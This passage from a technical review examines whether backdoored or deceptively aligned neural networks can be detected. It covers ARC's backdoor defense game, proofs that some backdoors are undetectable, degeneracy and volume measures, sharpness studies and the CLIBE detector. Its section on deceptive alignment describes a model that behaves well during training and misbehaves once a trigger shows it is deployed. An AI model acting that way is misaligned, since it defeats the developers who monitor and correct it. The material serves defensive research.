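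The trigger x\* has to be random because f and f\* are otherwise interchangeable. An attacker who could choose x\* would find two functions that disagree on one input and use either as the original. The attacker also has to choose f before learning x\*. Suppose every function in F answers 1 on exactly one input. If the attacker knew x\* before choosing f, f could be the function that answers 1 at x\*, and f\* the one that answers 1 at some other random input. Whether given f or f\*, the defender would see a function that answers 1 at one random input, together with an unrelated random input, and could only guess.

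### Defenders with unlimited computation

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible F is. The standard measure of flexibility is the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible combination of outputs. For example, the functions that output 1 when a number exceeds some threshold, and 0 otherwise, have VC dimension 1. They can produce either output for a single number, but for any two numbers, such as 3 and 5, no threshold gives 1 for the smaller and 0 for the larger.

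Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computation can win with probability close to 1 if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of F. More exactly, some defender wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε against every attacker, and no defender can guarantee a probability higher than the larger of ½ and 1 − ½(d − 1)ε.

The defender's winning strategy is to predict the original function's output on the suspicious input. To do this, the defender draws random inputs, labels them with the given function's outputs, trains a new function on them (a step called *distillation*) and runs it on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples and rejects if most predictions disagree with the given function's output. The samples must be large enough for good predictions but small enough that they probably exclude inputs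 on which f and f\* disagree, because the new functions may learn the backdoor from those inputs.

Suppose d = 10 and ε = 1/100,000. The proof uses 20,000 inputs per vote. On average, f and f\* disagree on at most 0.2 of these inputs, so at least 80% of the votes use only answers that the original function would also have given. The prediction method in the proof then errs on at most 0.05% of random inputs. With 2,000 votes, the defender wrongly rejects an original function at most 0.1% of the time and misses a backdoored one at most about 0.2% of the time, so the overall chance of winning is at least 99.8%.

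With the same d and ε = 1/9, the defender can do no better than guess. The attacker finds nine inputs on which F allows every combination of answers, makes those inputs equally likely, picks a random combination as f and flips the answer at x\*. The result is also a random combination, so the defender can't tell it from an unaltered one.

For neural networks, the VC dimension d is similar to the number of parameters, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. If d is one billion, the theorem guarantees a 99% chance of winning only if ε is below about 7 × 10⁻¹³, and each vote then takes 300 billion inputs. If D is the poisoned training data, even the rare triggers that Souly and colleagues planted are far too common for the theorem to guarantee anything. In practice, though, learning often works much better than VC bounds suggest, and a defense based on learning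 would benefit from that.

A second defense is closer to λ̂. It appears in the longer version of the paper, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), which credits Dmitry Vaintrob with an earlier form of the result. Instead of training new functions, the defender samples a function h near the given function f′, with probability proportional to

P(h) · exp( −m · dist(h, f′) )

Here P is a prior over functions, dist is the fraction of inputs on which h and f′ disagree, and m sets how closely h must match f′. The defender rejects if h and f′ disagree on the suspicious input. The distribution over h is much like the localized posterior with a behavioral loss, with m in place of nβ.

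The defense works because f and f\* are so similar that moving the center from one to the other changes the probability of any h by a factor of at most exp(2mε), or about 7.4 when m = 1/ε. Functions sampled around f rarely disagree with f at a random x\*, so functions sampled around f\* also rarely disagree with f there, which exposes the answer that f\* changed. The guarantee is the same as for distillation up to a logarithmic factor, but achieving it for every f requires a specially chosen prior. The paper suggests a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights as an approximation that takes little compute, but doesn't prove that it works.

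The theorem therefore gives some support for checking how the model's output on a single input varies as the weights change. *Interpreting Complexity* uses this check to flag trojan inputs that a language model has memorized. The theorem doesn't support using the whole-model λ̂, because a change at x\* alone would barely affect it.

### Defenders with limited computation

The prediction method in the first proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class *efficiently defendable* if a defender can win with any probability 1 − δ in time polynomial in the input length n and in 1/δ. The attacker must keep ε below the inverse of some polynomial in n and 1/δ, since even a defender with unlimited computing time loses if ε is large enough.

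A class is *efficiently learnable* if a polynomial-time algorithm can use random labeled examples to find, with high probability, a function that is right on nearly all inputs. Every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the learning algorithm for distillation. Some efficiently defendable classes are not efficiently learnable, at least when programs have access to a shared table of random answers. For example, a collection of random functions is too irregular to learn efficiently, but any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f\* and the defender can accept every time.

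Decision trees are a more natural case in which defense is easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only needs to count the questions on the way to the leaf. For trees with 1,000 leaves and δ = 1%, the defender rejects any input that takes 17 or more questions, which at most 1% of random inputs do. The two trees f and f\* disagree on every input that shares a leaf with x\* in both, so these inputs make up at most a fraction ε of all inputs. If ε is below 10⁻¹⁰, at least one of the two leaves must be at least 17 questions deep, and it is rarely the one in f, because the attacker chose f before seeing x\*.

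This defense is called *mechanistic* because it examines how the function computes its answer. But looking for unusual internal activity doesn't always work. Thomas Read found a logical formula that differs from a very simple one on a single input, yet each of its gates receives each possible combination of signals at least an eighth of the time, so the backdoor never produces a rare combination at any individual gate.

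Polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are essentially as expressive as neural networks, are not efficiently defendable if two cryptographic assumptions hold. The first is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The second is that there is an efficient form of *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way of rewriting circuits so that no efficient test can tell apart the rewritten versions of two circuits that compute the same function. Under these assumptions, the attacker can change a circuit's answer on just one input, and no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than guessing. Efficient learnability does guarantee a defense, so efficient defendability lies between efficient learnability and obfuscation.

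### What the limits mean for degeneracy estimates

The theorems so far are about detecting a triggered input. An auditor who compares λ̂ across models must instead tell a backdoored model from an honest one without a suspicious input to examine. Two papers prove limits on this task for some restricted classes of model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can reliably detect from the weights, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves the same for any test, efficient or not.

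In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) also study the second task, for attackers who replace part of the training data. They prove that no single detector works against every attack, even with unlimited computation, the whole training set and exact knowledge of the clean distribution. The theorem applies when the set of possible data points is infinite and the clean and poisoned data may overlap slightly. If that set is finite, their bound on the training set size a detector would need is more than 10^3,000 examples for images the size of those in CIFAR-10.

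| Result | Task | Defender's computation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, VC theorem | Spot a triggered input | Unlimited | Possible if ε is small compared with 1/d |
| Christiano and colleagues, circuits | Spot a triggered input | Polynomial time | Impossible under two cryptographic assumptions |
| *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* | Tell models apart | Polynomial time | Impossible for certain random-feature models under cryptographic assumptions |
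| Bogdanov and colleagues | Tell models apart | Unlimited | No reliable test for a restricted class of deep networks |
| Pichler and colleagues | Tell models apart | Unlimited | No single detector works against every attack |

An estimate λ̂ computed with a polynomial number of SGLD steps is an efficient test. Where a theorem rules out all efficient tests, λ̂ therefore can't separate honest from backdoored models, whatever the choice of β, γ or cutoff. The circuit theorem applies to per-input estimates in the same way. A limit on efficient tests may not apply to the exact λ, since nobody knows how to compute it efficiently for large networks. But the result of Bogdanov and colleagues does apply, because the honest and backdoored weights in their setting have almost the same probability distribution. Anything calculated from the weights then also has almost the same distribution in both cases,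 provided that the choice of data doesn't depend on the backdoor.

None of these results shows that λ̂ fails on ordinary poisoned networks. The cryptographic theorems cover only particular kinds of honest model and particular attackers. In the circuit theorem, even the original function is an obfuscated cryptographic one. Pichler and colleagues' theorem is broader but weaker, because one detector may catch an attack that defeats another. They conclude that detection requires an assumption about the attacker, whether explicit or implicit. For a test based on λ̂, the assumption is that the attacker's method measurably changes the degeneracy.

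A defender may also be able to neutralize a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer removes nearly all the errors. The paper's proofs for machine learning models require the correct answers to be close to a suitably simple function, such as a linear or polynomial one. In its setting, the attacker picks the input to corrupt but not the distribution, the reverse of ARC's game.

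### Attackers who only control the training data

An attacker who poisons training data has less control than one who writes the weights directly. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers whose rule for what counts as a trigger enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. A training procedure that plants such a rule is also an algorithm for learning the rule from labeled examples, so a defender with as many labeled examples can run the same procedure and recover it. If a rule is too hard to learn efficiently, the attacker can't plant it efficiently this way.

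Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 integers between 0 and 1,023. Under one rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attackers' models applied the rule to new sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders with the same number of examples reached 85% to 93%. The other rule depended on a secretly weighted sum of all 16 numbers, modulo 1,024. Accuracy on new sequences stayed near 50% for both attackers and defenders, although the attackers' models had memorized most of their training examples.

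The obfuscation theorem therefore doesn't apply to backdoors planted in this way. But Kaneko's defender starts with labeled examples of triggered inputs, which an auditor usually lacks. The result is about working out what triggers a backdoor from these examples. It doesn't address how to find the first example or how to tell whether a model has a backdoor.

### Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment

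ARC studies backdoors because of *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can behave differently later. In the analogy, f is a cooperative model, f\* is a deceptive one that behaves like f on nearly all training inputs, and the trigger is an input that shows the model it is no longer in training. Treating training as an adversary is cautious when nobody can predict what model it will produce. Spotting triggered inputs is a realistic goal because developers can monitor a model while people use it.

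ARC also argues that ε would probably be small enough for the VC theorem to apply. If the number of training examples is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, a model that misbehaved on much more than 1/d of its inputs would do so repeatedly during training, and training would remove the behavior.

The weakest part of the analogy is the random trigger. The defenses in the game rely on x\* being random, but a deceptive model would choose when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation. With distillation, training a new model from scratch could also produce deception again for the same reasons. ARC worries that many forms of regularization, which push toward simpler or more typical functions, would favor deceptive models, since goal-directed reasoning may be more general than the alternatives. Sampling around the trained weights would have a similar problem if the hidden behavior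 arose because it belonged to a large low-loss region, since many sampled models would share it. The longer version of the paper gives a more hopeful view of sampling, because the sampled functions depend little on small changes to f and so might expose odd behavior already in the original function.

The negative results also apply imperfectly to ordinary trained networks. Proving a worst-case theorem requires only some model that defeats the defender, and ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a cryptographically obfuscated circuit. ARC still takes a looser form of obfuscation seriously because trained networks are already hard for people to understand. Developers also have information that the defender in the game lacks. The attacker in the circuit theorem uses a secret key, and a defender who had it could easily spot the trigger. Hilton (2024) therefore concludes in *Backdoors as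 an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* that developers should examine the training data and watch the model during training to see when a backdoor appears. ARC proposes versions of the game that would give the defender a record of the attacker's computation, limit the attacker's computing budget or require the original function to come from a dataset.

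## Small models with equal training loss and different behavior on new inputs

The proved limits concern worst-case attackers, so they don't settle what happens in ordinary training, where nobody is trying to defeat the test. Researchers have studied ordinary training in networks so small that they know in advance which solutions the data allow. Two kinds of network can fit the training data about equally well and still behave differently on other inputs. Researchers can currently tell which kind gradient descent has found only by examining the network after training. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists predicting which kind it will find as an open problem.

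How much an auditor can learn from such an experiment depends on whether the measured data included the inputs on which the two kinds of network behave differently, and whether the difference in λ exceeded the spread of the estimates. Even a clear difference helps only if the auditor could tell from λ alone which network was the unwanted one.

### Two ways of checking brackets

Wang and Murfet returned to the bracket task described earlier, using 30 of Li and colleagues' transformers. The 200,000 training strings had up to 40 brackets each. Half were properly nested, and half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Two algorithms, which Wang and Murfet call Equal-Count and Nested, classify all of these strings correctly. Equal-Count checks only whether the numbers match, and Nested checks the nesting. They disagree only on strings such as "))((", which Nested correctly rejects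 and Equal-Count accepts. The training data contained no such strings. The three networks closest to Nested scored about 91% on them, and the two closest to Equal-Count scored 0.1% or less.

Wang and Murfet wanted to control which algorithm training produces. By the free energy formula, data that raise λ for Nested should make Equal-Count more common. To find such data, they estimated how much λ changes when a single training string gets slightly more weight, which they call the string's *susceptibility*. They calculated it from SGLD samples as a covariance between the average loss and the loss on that string. They did this for 1,024 strings and looked for those on which Nested and Equal-Count networks differed most.

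Two types of string stood out. *Almost nested* strings would be valid without two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". In *almost equal* strings, the numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by two, and the running count of closing brackets is higher for most of the string, as in "))()". Both algorithms reject every string of either type, so adding more of them gives no direct evidence about how to treat "))((".

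Wang and Murfet built two new datasets. They added 36,600 almost nested strings to one and 76,000 almost equal strings to the other, counting repeats, and removed other invalid strings to make room. They measured λ on each dataset for 15 of the existing networks. They also trained 100 new networks on each dataset and on the original one.

| Training data | Change in λ for Equal-Count networks | Change in λ for Nested networks | Mean accuracy of new networks on excluded strings |
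|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 31.0% |
| More almost nested strings | Negligible | Large rise | 0.4% |
| More almost equal strings | Fall | Larger fall | 49.7% |

With more almost nested strings, all 100 new networks learned Equal-Count. The almost equal strings also moved training in the intended direction, but not through the change in λ that Wang and Murfet had expected. They had expected λ to rise for Equal-Count, but it fell for both algorithms. They suggest that the data changed too much for a method based on small changes.

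The excluded strings were in none of the three datasets, so λ responded to a difference between algorithms that give the same answers on all the measured data. The toy networks in the theory section did not show whether this ever happens. But Wang and Murfet plot their estimates without listing the values, and they discuss how λ changes with the data, not which algorithm starts with the higher λ. Most networks trained on the original data learned Equal-Count, which would make sense if Equal-Count had the lower λ. In that case, a high λ would indicate that a network had learned the intended rule.

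The change in λ between datasets is more informative than any single value. An auditor could measure a network's λ on the original strings, then add almost nested strings and measure it again. A large rise would suggest Nested, and almost no change would suggest Equal-Count. Running this test doesn't require the excluded strings, but Wang and Murfet used them to design it. They found the almost nested strings by comparing networks that they had already sorted by their answers to the excluded ones.

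### Memorizing and generalizing in modular addition

In *grokking*, a network fits its training data early, performs badly on new data for a long time and then improves abruptly as training continues. The usual task is to add two numbers modulo a prime p. A network can memorize the answers to the training pairs or learn a method that works for all pairs, and both give the same training accuracy.

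In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tracked λ̂ through this process for p = 53, using a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units that each square their input. They computed λ̂ from the training pairs alone and averaged it over 100 random seeds. While training accuracy stayed almost constant, λ̂ rose to a peak and then declined, and accuracy on held-out pairs rose sharply. They interpret this as a move from a complicated memorizing solution to a simpler general one. An auditor would hope for this pattern, because the measurement did not use the inputs on which the two solutions differ, and the unwanted solution had the higher λ.

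Their formulas support this interpretation less clearly. For K hidden units, with K well above 2p − 1 and well below p², they derive

memorizing: ½p(2p − 1) ≤ λ ≤ ½pK

generalizing: λ = ½K(3p − 1)

With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formulas give a λ between about 2,800 and 27,100 for memorizing and about 80,900 for generalizing, which is the reverse of the order in the experiment. Cullen and colleagues note that the generalizing formula assumes all the hidden units do distinct work, and that K should otherwise be replaced by the number of units that do. The generalizing λ would fall below the whole memorizing range only if that number were 35 or less. But they also found that λ̂ for generalizing networks grows in proportion to K, which suggests that wider networks use their extra units. The two formulas also count different weights, because the memorizing one treats the first layer as frozen,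 so comparing them can't show which solution has the higher λ.

Because λ grows with K, a wide network that has learned the general method can have a higher λ than a narrow one that has memorized the training data. Comparing λ therefore makes sense only between networks of equal width.

In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on the same task, again with p = 53, and estimated λ before and after grokking in the 168 that grokked. The change in free energy between the two points was only weakly related to how long the transition took. In a side experiment on fitting sine waves, a wide ReLU network that memorized the data had a lower λ̂ than a linear model, built from sines and cosines, that generalized. This shows that memorizing need not mean a higher λ, but the two models had different architectures,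 so it doesn't show how λ would rank two networks of the same kind.

Volume measurements in modular addition suggest the opposite of what Cullen and colleagues found with λ̂. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) extended training on arithmetic modulo 97 from 500 to 5,000 passes over the data. Training loss hardly changed and test accuracy rose greatly, but the region of low training loss around the network steadily shrank. By this measure, the general solution occupies a smaller volume than the memorizing one.

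The two results are compatible, because volume at a fixed tolerance depends on both how steep the loss is and how many directions affect it. Suppose one network has two weights that each contribute w²/2 to the loss. A second network has one weight that contributes 500,000w² and another that can take any value between −1 and 1 without effect. λ is 1 for the first network and ½ for the second, but at a tolerance of 0.01 the second network's low-loss region is about 110 times smaller. Cullen and colleagues observed something similar late in training, when λ̂ kept falling while the total curvature of the loss began to rise. An auditor who switched from λ to volume could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about the same network.

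### Local volume of poisoned image classifiers

Scherlis and Belrose tested local volume on an image classifier that they had deliberately trained to generalize badly. The classifier was a version of ConvNeXt Atto, a convolutional network with 3.4 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10 with an extra loss term that rewarded poor performance on a separate set of images. It still reached a low loss on its ordinary training images but did worse on new images than a normally trained version. They call the network *poisoned*, although it has no trigger and makes its mistakes on ordinary photographs.

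They defined each network's neighborhood by a change in its outputs of less than 0.01 nats, averaged over the measured images. On 1,024 held-out images, the poisoned network had the smaller local volume. These were ordinary test images, not the ones on which they had rewarded poor performance, but the poisoned network already does worse on them. It also had the smaller volume on the clean training images, where the two networks behave alike. This second result is more telling. It is some of the best evidence that bad behavior on other inputs can affect the local volume measured on clean data.

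Scherlis and Belrose plot the gap in local volume between a poisoned network and a normal one, but they don't give a number for it. The base-ten logarithms of the volumes run into the millions, so even a small gap on the plot is an enormous ratio. Because they describe only one network of each kind, it is unclear how much local volume varies between training runs.

The method also nearly always underestimates the volume, because random directions tend to miss the few directions in which the neighborhood extends furthest. The probability of overestimating by m orders of magnitude is at most 10^(−m), so each estimate is a reliable lower bound. But the neighborhood with the larger estimate can still have the smaller volume. For example, suppose one neighborhood extends 1 along half of its axes and 10 along the rest, and another extends 2 along every axis. In a high-dimensional space, the first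 is far larger, because its axes have a geometric mean of about 3.2. Yet nearly every random direction reaches its edge at a distance of about 1.4, so it looks smaller. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by sampling more often along directions that seem flat, using information already stored by the training algorithm. The poisoned network has the smaller estimated volume with or without this correction.

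A smaller local volume doesn't establish a higher λ, so it is less clear that λ would have shown the same gap. For tolerances between 0.00001 and 0.01 nats, the volume around the ConvNeXt networks scales roughly with exponent n/2, where n is the number of parameters, as it would in a model with no degeneracy. If the exponent is about the same for both networks, the gap lies mainly in the constant factor. However, the exponent may be an artifact of the method, since the loss along a random direction is almost always close to quadratic.

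The kind of damage may explain why it showed up on clean images. Fan and colleagues note that a classifier with a large low-loss region has decision boundaries far from the training examples, since otherwise small weight changes would push some examples across them. If a network must misclassify some ordinary photographs but classify similar ones correctly, its boundaries must pass close to many correctly classified examples. A backdoor with a conspicuous trigger doesn't require such boundaries near ordinary images, so it is more like the toy detector in the theory section that stays off by a comfortable margin.

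Fan and colleagues obtained similar results with a simpler method. They added wrongly labeled images to the training data and measured the volume using only the correctly labeled ones. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, the resulting networks usually had much smaller volumes. Adding wrongly labeled images equal to about 3% of the original dataset was enough to have a noticeable effect, although when there were few such images, the networks trained on them had larger volumes for some random seeds on CIFAR-10.

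### When the unwanted network is the simpler one

Fan and colleagues also compared networks trained on different amounts of correctly labeled data. A network trained on 60 digits and one trained on all 60,000 both fit the same 60 digits. The first classified about 67.5% of test images correctly, and the second 97.7%. When Fan and colleagues measured the loss on only those 60 digits, the less accurate network had the larger volume. They found the same on CIFAR-10.

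In both of their experiments, the networks fit all the data used for the measurement, but one did much worse on new inputs. The worse network had the smaller volume when it was trained on wrong labels and the larger volume when it was trained on too little data. This is probably because anything a network learns beyond the measured data, whether wrong labels or additional correct digits, constrains its weights further and reduces the volume. So neither high nor low values of volume or λ consistently mark a network as suspect.

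The differences on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were large compared with the variation between random seeds. The differences were about as large as that variation on modular arithmetic and on a small task of separating two spirals, so one could conclude little from a single measurement on those tasks.

Simple unwanted behavior can also arise in reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error to earn rewards. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to find cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. In some episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. Early in training, the agent moved up or left with equal probability, regardless of where the cheese was. It learned to go straight to the cheese only later. Elliott and colleagues used *regret*, the difference between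 the best possible average reward and the agent's own, instead of a loss. As the agent improved, regret fell in steps and λ̂ rose.

Going to the corner is a standard example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. If the cheese were always in the corner during training, an agent that took the shortest route there would earn as much as one that looked for the cheese. Wang and Murfet suggest that training may favor such behavior because it is simpler. In the experiment, however, some training episodes had cheese in other places, and the early policy had higher regret. The result shows which policy is simpler, but it doesn't test whether λ can distinguish the two policies when they do equally well in training.

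Across 25 random seeds, λ̂ for the early policy was 28.4 ± 5.7, an uncertainty of 20% for a single policy in a simple grid. This gives a rough idea of how large a difference in λ̂ must be to be meaningful.

### The volume hypothesis

Some researchers expect networks that generalize well to take up far more of the low-loss weight space than networks that don't. Under this *volume hypothesis*, training tends to find networks that generalize well simply because there are more of them. If the hypothesis always held, a small volume would be a reasonable warning sign of poor generalization.

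Earlier tests of the hypothesis disagreed. One group drew weights at random until a network fit a training set of up to 32 examples, and these networks generalized worse than ones trained by gradient descent. Another group studied larger datasets with methods from molecular simulation and found that typical low-loss networks often generalized as well as trained ones.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) tests whether dataset size explains the disagreement. It uses networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, so volume can be measured by counting networks. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time and steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. The amount of steering needed to visit all combinations equally shows how many networks have each combination. These counts give the test accuracy that a randomly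 chosen network with perfect training accuracy would almost certainly have.

For the smallest network and 30 MNIST images, that accuracy was 28.5%, compared with 58.7% for gradient descent. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap narrowed in most comparisons as the data grew, but gradient descent was still 5 to 14 percentage points ahead in all of them at 600 images. Volume therefore explains more of the result when there is more data, but not all of it. The networks had at most about 152,000 weights, and the longest runs took more than three weeks.

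Whether the hypothesis holds also depends on architecture. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network, the hypothesis fails when the network is wide enough relative to its depth and holds when it is deep enough relative to its width.

Even where the hypothesis is true, it doesn't justify distrusting a network with a small local volume. Pakman and colleagues define the hypothesis in terms of the total volume of all the networks that generalize well, while Scherlis and Belrose measure the neighborhood of one network. Many small neighborhoods can have a larger total volume than a few large ones, so a typical good network could still have a small neighborhood. Pakman and colleagues add that generalization depends on the test data as well as the training set. An auditor therefore can't use a volume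 measured on the training data by itself to identify the networks that fail on some other set of inputs.

EleutherAI, the research group that developed the local volume method, later found that local volume predicted little about how networks learn. The group first measured it at 100 random initializations of each of many architectures, which varied in depth, activation function and weight scale. They expected deeper networks and larger weights to give more complex functions and therefore smaller volumes, but found no such pattern. They then trained networks on modular addition. Volume generally fell during training, but ReLU and GELU networks (GELU is a smoothed ReLU) had similar volumes even though more of the GELU networks grokked. EleutherAI concluded that a single number is unlikely to capture what a network tends to learn. The group has also applied local volume to misaligned language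 models.

These results make it harder to treat the gap in the poisoned ConvNeXt comparison as an example of a general rule. They don't contradict that comparison, which held the architecture fixed and damaged one of the networks on purpose.

### Changes in λ while the loss stays constant

An auditor who has saved copies of a network from different points in training can compare their λ̂ values. If λ̂ changes while the training loss stays flat, the solution has changed in a way the loss doesn't show. Cullen and colleagues' grokking runs come close to this case. Training accuracy stayed nearly constant while λ̂ changed along with the network's behavior on new inputs.

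A change in λ̂ doesn't always mean that behavior has changed. In the cheese experiment, λ̂ gradually declined in every run after the agent had learned to go straight to the cheese, although the policy and the regret didn't change significantly. Elliott and colleagues could calculate the regret exactly, instead of estimating it from a sample, because the grid has only 14,520 possible states. There was no hidden behavior to find, so an auditor who treated any drift in λ̂ as a warning would have raised a false alarm in every run.

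An estimate can also change when the exact λ doesn't. In the earlier two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)², λ is the same at a = b = 1 as at a = 10, b = 0.1, but the loss curves about 50 times as sharply at the second point. With the settings Wang and Murfet used for the bracket networks, nβ = 100 and γ = 500, the steep direction adds about 0.22 to λ̂ at the first point and 0.49 at the second. Training that only rescaled the weights could therefore more than double the estimate.

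A rise or fall in λ̂ also doesn't show whether the network is getting better or worse. In Cullen and colleagues' runs, the network memorized first, and λ̂ fell as it generalized. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), the linear regression transformers mentioned earlier generalized first, and λ̂ rose as they specialized. The loss fell at the same time, so this change wasn't hidden.

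λ is undefined on some of the flat stretches in a training run, where the weights are at a *saddle point* and the loss curves upward in some directions but falls in others. *Math for AI safety* notes that the region with loss below the usual tolerance then includes weights with much lower loss, so its volume doesn't shrink to zero as the tolerance does. The sampler still returns a number, but it isn't an estimate of λ.

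Which of two networks has the larger local volume can depend on when in training it is measured. In Scherlis and Belrose's experiment, the poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training. Its volume fell below the normal network's only at about 30,000 steps, when its loss on held-out images and its loss on the images chosen for poor performance began to diverge strongly. They suggest that the extra term in the loss at first only slowed the network's learning, which kept its volume large, and that overfitting reduced the volume later.

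## Sharpness and flatness of backdoored image classifiers

The poisoned network that Scherlis and Belrose tested had no trigger. Researchers who study triggers have worked mostly on image classifiers, which take little enough compute to train by the hundred in matched clean and backdoored versions. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes how a developer with enough labeled examples of both can train a second classifier to recognize poisoned weights. Studies of the loss surface of these networks have usually measured sharpness rather than λ, and their results conflict on whether a backdoor makes a network sharper or flatter.

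Much of the disagreement comes from measuring curvature on different data. A researcher who has the trigger can use clean images, triggered images labeled with the attacker's chosen class, or triggered images labeled with their true class. An auditor usually has only clean images.

### Curvature on clean and triggered images

In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) put 20 backdoor attacks and 32 defenses into one code base and ran 11,492 attack-defense pairings. To analyze sharpness, they trained PreAct-ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the data poisoned. They estimated the Hessian from 1,024 images, separately for clean and triggered images.

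On clean images, most of the backdoored networks were at fairly flat points of the loss surface. The exception was the network backdoored with WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image. Its largest eigenvalue on clean images was 176.2, and Wu and colleagues conclude that a backdoor can also affect how a network learns clean images.

On triggered images, the sharpness of the loss depended on the attack. These images evidently had the attacker's labels, because Wu and colleagues treat the backdoored networks as being at a minimum of the loss on them. For three attacks that add the same kind of pattern to every image (LF, SIG and TrojanNN), the loss was even flatter than on clean images. For attacks that tailor the trigger to each image (Input-Aware, SSBA and WaNet), it could be very sharp. It was also very sharp for BadNets, which stamps the same small patch on every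 image. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because the patch sends an unusually strong signal along one path through the network.

The loss function may explain some of this pattern. If a network gives the labeled class probability q, the curvature of the loss with respect to that class's score is q(1 − q). This is about 0.01 at 99% confidence and 0.0001 at 99.99%. A backdoor that responds to its trigger with near certainty can therefore look very flat.

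Wu and colleagues compare attacks only with one another, so a "fairly flat" network could still be sharper than a clean network trained in the same way. Even 176.2 is hard to interpret without that clean baseline. The contrast between clean and triggered images is more useful for flagging individual inputs, which is the aim of *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026).

### The case that backdoors sharpen the minimum

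Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, concluded more definitely that backdoored networks reach sharper minima than clean ones. They trained clean and backdoored versions of the same architecture on CIFAR-10 and tracked the largest eigenvalue during training. After about 100 passes over the data, the eigenvalue was much higher for all four kinds of backdoored network than for the clean one. They report similar results for other architectures and datasets. They attribute the sharper minima to backdoored networks having to learn two data distributions instead of one.

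Their introduction describes these minima as sharper with respect to clean data, but the appendix defines the measured data as clean images plus triggered images, all with their true labels. A backdoored network assigns the triggered images to the attacker's class, so it is badly wrong on part of this data, and its weights are not at a minimum of the measured loss. For the same reason, Wu and colleagues consider sharpness on triggered images meaningless for networks that have been through a defense.

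Karim and colleagues also offer a theorem that the loss gradient has a larger *Lipschitz constant* for triggered images than for clean ones. This constant is the smallest number L such that moving the weights by a distance r never changes the gradient by more than L·r. A larger constant would allow greater curvature.

The proof assumes that a small group of weights controls the response to the trigger and that a small change to these weights switches the response off. It also assumes that small changes to the other weights barely affect the recognition of ordinary images. These assumptions already contain most of the conclusion, because if a small step changes the gradient a lot on triggered images and only a little on clean ones, the constant that bounds the curvature must be larger for triggered images. That bound covers all possible weights, so a larger constant doesn't establish that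 the loss is sharper at the trained weights.

To remove backdoors, Karim and colleagues pushed networks toward flatter regions of the loss landscape. They fine-tuned each network on a small clean dataset with a penalty on the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which takes less computation than the Hessian it replaces. In one comparison of seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on at least 99% of images before fine-tuning and on 0.4% to 2.6% afterward. Fine-tuning without the penalty reduced the trigger's success rate to between 3% and 9%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on flattening.

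Other ways of removing a backdoor can make a network sharper. Wu and colleagues measured sharpness after four defenses against BadNets and Blended, an attack that overlays a faint picture on each image. The loss generally became sharper on both clean and triggered images, although two of the defenses left it flat on clean ones. High curvature therefore doesn't indicate that a network still has a backdoor.

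### Searching for a weight change that activates the backdoor

A more successful approach looks for a particular kind of weight change instead of measuring curvature at the trained weights. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), presented at the 2025 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), describes such a detector for text classifiers. A similar method exists for images.

The detector targets triggers that are properties of a whole text, such as a poetic style or an unusual sentence structure. Methods that try to reconstruct the trigger often fail on these because there is no fixed word to find. Zeng and colleagues reason that the network has units that respond to the trigger and shift the output toward the attacker's class. These units are normally inactive on clean text, but a suitable change to the weights can activate them without the trigger.

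1. Collect ordinary sentences that the suspect model classifies with high confidence.
2. Choose a source class and a possible target class, and set aside up to 80 sentences from the source class.
3. Adjust the weights of one attention layer, within a fixed limit, until the model assigns those sentences to the target class.
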